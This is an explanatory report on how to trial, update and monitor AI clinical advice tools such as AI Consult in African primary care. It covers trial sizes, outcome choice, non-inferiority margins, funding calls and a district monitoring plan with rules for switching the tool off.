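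If a trial has too few clinics, enrolling more patients at each one can't make it large enough. The design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients in each group and *ρ* measures how alike they are. A design effect of 1.5 with 90 patients per officer gives a *ρ* of about 0.0056. If researchers randomise whole clinics and *ρ* is the same within each clinic, 50 clinics can never give more information than about 8,900 independent patients (50 ÷ 0.0056), however many people they enrol. Detecting the fall from 2% to 1.5% takes 21,600, so a pilot in 50 clinics would be too small. The trial would need at least 120 clinics, and with 200, each would have to enrol about 300 patients. Horizon1000 could supply that many clinics.

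### What "no serious events" rules out

When a trial finds no serious event caused by a tool, the rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. For the 4,693 patients in AI Consult's arm of the trial this is 0.00064, or about 6 in 10,000, which is the one in 1,600 given earlier. (The limits given earlier for models that made no dangerous errors in 100 or 312 cases come from a stricter version, with 3.7 in place of 3.)

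A study would have to follow 30,000 patients without a harmful event to rule out a rate of harm above 1 in 10,000. Few trials will be that large, so evidence about rare harm has to come mainly from rollout.

The rule also depends on reviewers recognising every harm the tool causes. They would find it much harder to link a death to a green tick that reassured a tired officer than to a wrong dose on the screen.

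### Which outcome, and how much harm to allow?

The Kenyan trial's main measure, treatment failure, combined several outcomes. This gives researchers more events to count, but a wrong prescription counts as much as a death, so the total could fall even if deaths rose. Agweyu and colleagues call the choice of outcome for such a general tool an open question.

A trial can be much smaller if it measures a more common outcome. In the Rwandan ePOCT+ study, clinical failure affected about 13% of the children who received usual care. Detecting a one-fifth reduction from that rate takes about 8,100 patients, compared with 58,000 if the rate is 2%. But many of the children counted as clinical failures may only have had a lingering cough.

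A sensible trial would use treatment failure as its main outcome, report deaths and admissions separately, and include at least one measure that doesn't depend on anyone's notes. That measure could be a laboratory test offered to every patient with certain symptoms, or visits from standardised patients. The trial should also record referrals and the length of consultations.

Most trials test whether a tool is better than usual care, whereas a non-inferiority trial tests whether researchers can rule out that it is worse by more than a set amount, called the margin. The Tanzanian ePOCT+ trial set its margin at a 30% relative increase in clinical failure. AI Consult would have met this margin for treatment failure, where the data are compatible with an increase of at most 8%, but not for deaths and admissions, where they are compatible with a near doubling. This is weak evidence, though, because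 the margin for AI Consult would have been chosen after its results were known.

Margins are easier to judge as numbers of people. In a district with 400,000 visits a year, a 30% rise in treatment failure from 2% would mean 2,400 more failures, many of them return visits. A 30% rise in deaths and admissions from 0.35% would mean 420 more, which no health minister should accept. A trial would need about 28,500 patients to rule out the first rise and about 166,000 to rule out the second, and halving either margin would quadruple the number of patients needed. One trial can therefore use a strict margin for treatment failure, but strict limits on deaths will need several pooled trials or a rollout with a comparison group.

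### Does a new model need a new trial?

PATH (2025) announced the Kenyan trial in March 2025, and the results came out in June 2026. By then GPT-4o was out of date. If every new version needed its own trial, no tool could use a current model.

The tests to repeat should depend on what has changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| New model, with the same task, users and screen | Written cases and silent running, then a switch at a few facilities first |
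| New alert thresholds or a new layout | Silent running and supervised use |
| New type of health worker, new language or a much smaller model | All stages up to supervised use, and usually a trial |
| Tool acts without a worker's decision | All stages, including a trial |

Testing a new model is cheap because real notes are already available from use of the old one. Running 5,000 of them through the new model would cost about $200 at AI Consult's rate. Doctors need to read only the pairs of old and new replies that differ in a way that could matter. If there are 300 such pairs and two doctors read each one, the cost is about $5,500 at the Rwandan study's price per assessment. The doctors should look for new dangerous errors even if average performance improves, because the average can hide them, as it did with HelpMum's retrained vaccination model.

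Testing a new model on stored notes can't show whether staff will treat it differently. They may check a more accurate model less carefully and miss its rarer mistakes, so a few facilities should switch first while the others stay on the old version for comparison.

Regulators can allow updates without requiring a new application each time. PATH describes "predetermined change control plans", which set out in advance how a maker will manage updates. These plans appeared in guidance from regulators in rich countries in 2023, and South Africa's regulator has identified the need for them for generative AI. They would also suit Rwanda, where an upgrade can require a new application.

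### What researchers and funders are asking for

In *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, Brey and colleagues propose five tests for ministries, suppliers and funders:

1. Does the tool help at the clinician's hardest moment, such as a high-risk decision without tests or full records?
2. Does it make "invisible" patients visible, including those who move, miss follow-up or attend several clinics?
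3. Does the evidence come from real clinical conditions, with results for workload and referrals, and safety broken down by place, language and gender?
4. Can people understand, review and correct its decisions?
5. Does it protect health workers, or leave them to take the blame for its errors?

They write that failing any one test should slow expansion. AI Consult does well on the fourth, since clinicians can override it and the record keeps an audit trail. The evidence that it meets the first is weak because the trial left out emergencies. The tests are useful for finding gaps, but they set no numerical thresholds, so a supplier and a ministry could disagree about whether a tool has passed.

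PATH and its network of partner institutions drew up a learning agenda, a research plan for 2025 to 2027 that covers local languages, voice tools, evaluation, governance, local capacity and infrastructure. On evaluation, it calls for shared libraries of local cases, common measures and studies of cost. On governance, it calls for regulators to test ways of watching tools after release, including reports from clinicians and automated audits.

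From late 2024 to mid-2025, the University of Birmingham ran "evaluation clinics" with teams working in six countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Most of the tools tested did well on core clinical content but were weaker on empathy, phrasing and clear next steps. Maternal health teams also found that models missed some local danger signs. According to the agenda, many ministries and regulators lack the technical staff to judge such results, and often leave the decision to outside partners.

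The largest dedicated source of funding is Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH). The Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation have committed US$60 million to it over three years, according to Wellcome's *EVAH*. J-PAL, a research organisation known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, and the African Population and Health Research Center help to run it.

EVAH's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers up to $1 million for three- to 12-month studies of how a tool works in practice, and up to $3 million for one- to two-year studies of its effects on patients and health systems. Lead applicants must be based in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia, and at least 80% of the money must go to organisations there. From June 2026, applicants were due to hear whether they had reached the funders' final checks. J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative*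 confirms that the call has closed, but no list of funded studies appears to be public yet.

The grants are large enough for some of the missing trials. Three million dollars would provide about $83 per patient in a 36,000-patient trial, which seems feasible, but only about $9 per patient in a 335,000-patient trial of deaths and admissions. EVAH also excludes chatbots that are not part of a health worker's normal workflow and supervision. This suits a programme about health systems, but it leaves out the ordinary chatbots that many staff may already be using.

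### The case against waiting

Care without AI is often poor, and the trial results lean towards a benefit. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. In a district with 400,000 visits a year, that is between 5,200 fewer failures and 400 more, with a best estimate of 2,000 fewer. The model would cost about $16,000. A newer model would probably give better advice, and by the time a trial of it ended, an even better one would be available. A health official who had only these figures could reasonably choose to start now.

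The Devex opinion article *Africa's AI health moment is here* makes a moral case that carefully introduced AI could help reduce the heavy burden of preventable death and error in African primary care. It also asks whether enthusiasts are honest about how much work remains.

The main weakness in the case is that the figures come from Penda. Applying them to public dispensaries means assuming that nurses there would respond to advice as Penda's clinical officers did, and would have similar laboratories and records. In Kano, the CHEWs' plans barely improved, and even at Penda, better notes did not lead to clearly better recoveries.

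The full cost is also much more than $16,000. If the tool adds one minute to each visit, 400,000 visits take an extra 6,700 hours, the working time of about three full-time nurses. Extra tests and referrals could cost families more than the software costs the district. Foreign aid for health is falling, so money for the tool may come from the budget for medicines or salaries. Rethink Priorities' *AI for health* tried to estimate the cost-effectiveness of such projects and found few that combined advanced AI with good measurement of outcomes.

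Trust is also scarce, and a nurse who learns to ignore a bad tool may ignore the better one that replaces it. Richard Riley, the trial's senior statistician, argues in the University of Birmingham announcement that robust trials set realistic expectations of what AI can do.

Urgency is a poor reason to skip the early stages. Testing on written cases and silent running take two or three months and cost thousands of dollars, and either could reveal that the tool sends sick children home. Urgency is a better reason not to wait for a full trial. A district can instead introduce the tool at some facilities now and others later, in random order, so that patients start to get any benefit while researchers measure it.

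### A monitoring plan for one district

A district with 40 dispensaries and health centres, each seeing 40 patients a day for 250 days a year, would have 400,000 visits annually. The plan assumes that facilities have electronic records and that the tool has passed the earlier stages.

For every visit, the software should log the note it sent, the reply, the version of the model and its instructions, the worker's cadre, any changes the worker then made, and the length of the visit. It should also log failed requests. The log should use a code in place of the patient's name, and the facility should keep the key so that staff can trace a patient who needs a call.

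A panel of four could review the log: the district's clinical lead, a dispensary nurse, a pharmacist, and a clinician from outside the district with no ties to the supplier or its funders. Each week they should read 60 randomly chosen visits, including those with green ticks, and every visit that staff have reported. At ten minutes per visit, reading the random sample would take ten hours. A year of this would cost about $28,600 at the Rwandan study's price per assessment, more than the model itself.

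Records alone can make a tool look better than it is, so every three months a physician should spend a few days at several facilities re-examining patients after the nurse has seen them.

The district hospital can help find serious harm. If 0.35% of patients die or need admission within two weeks, the district should expect about 1,400 such cases a year, or 27 a week. A hospital clerk can check whether each patient had recently visited one of the facilities. Chance alone would rarely push the weekly number to 43, so a week like that needs an explanation. The cause may be malaria season, in which case facilities not yet using the tool would show the same rise. The district should measure its own normal rate first, because the 0.35% comes from Penda's patients.

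Each facility should also work without the tool on one randomly chosen day a month. This keeps staff prepared for power cuts and lets the panel check whether their unaided decisions are getting worse.

Reporting harm has to be quicker than it was in Kano. Staff should be able to do it with one tap on "unsafe", and there should be a telephone number on the wall for families and for staff whose screens have failed. A panel member should reply within one working day, and managers should never count reports against the people who make them.

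The district should agree its switch-off rules before the first patient:

| Event | Response | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reply gives a dangerous dose or keeps an emergency patient at the dispensary | Turn off that function everywhere the same day | Clinical lead |
| Advice probably contributed to a death or serious injury | Turn off the whole tool until outside reviewers have read the log | Clinical lead |
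| Seven or more dangerous replies in four weeks of random reviews | Turn off the tool and repeat silent running | Panel |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Return to the old version, or turn off the tool | Clinical lead |
| The tool keeps freezing or losing its connection | Turn it off at that facility | Nurse or clinical officer in charge |

The limit of seven is based on an assumed 1% rate of dangerous replies in silent running. Four weeks of reviews cover 240 visits, so at that rate the panel would expect two or three dangerous replies, and would see seven or more only about 1% of the time.

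Turning the tool off could also do harm. If it prevents 2,000 treatment failures a year across the district, each working day without it means about eight more, so the panel should meet within a week. Before turning the tool back on, the panel should test the corrected version on the notes that exposed the fault and on a new random sample.
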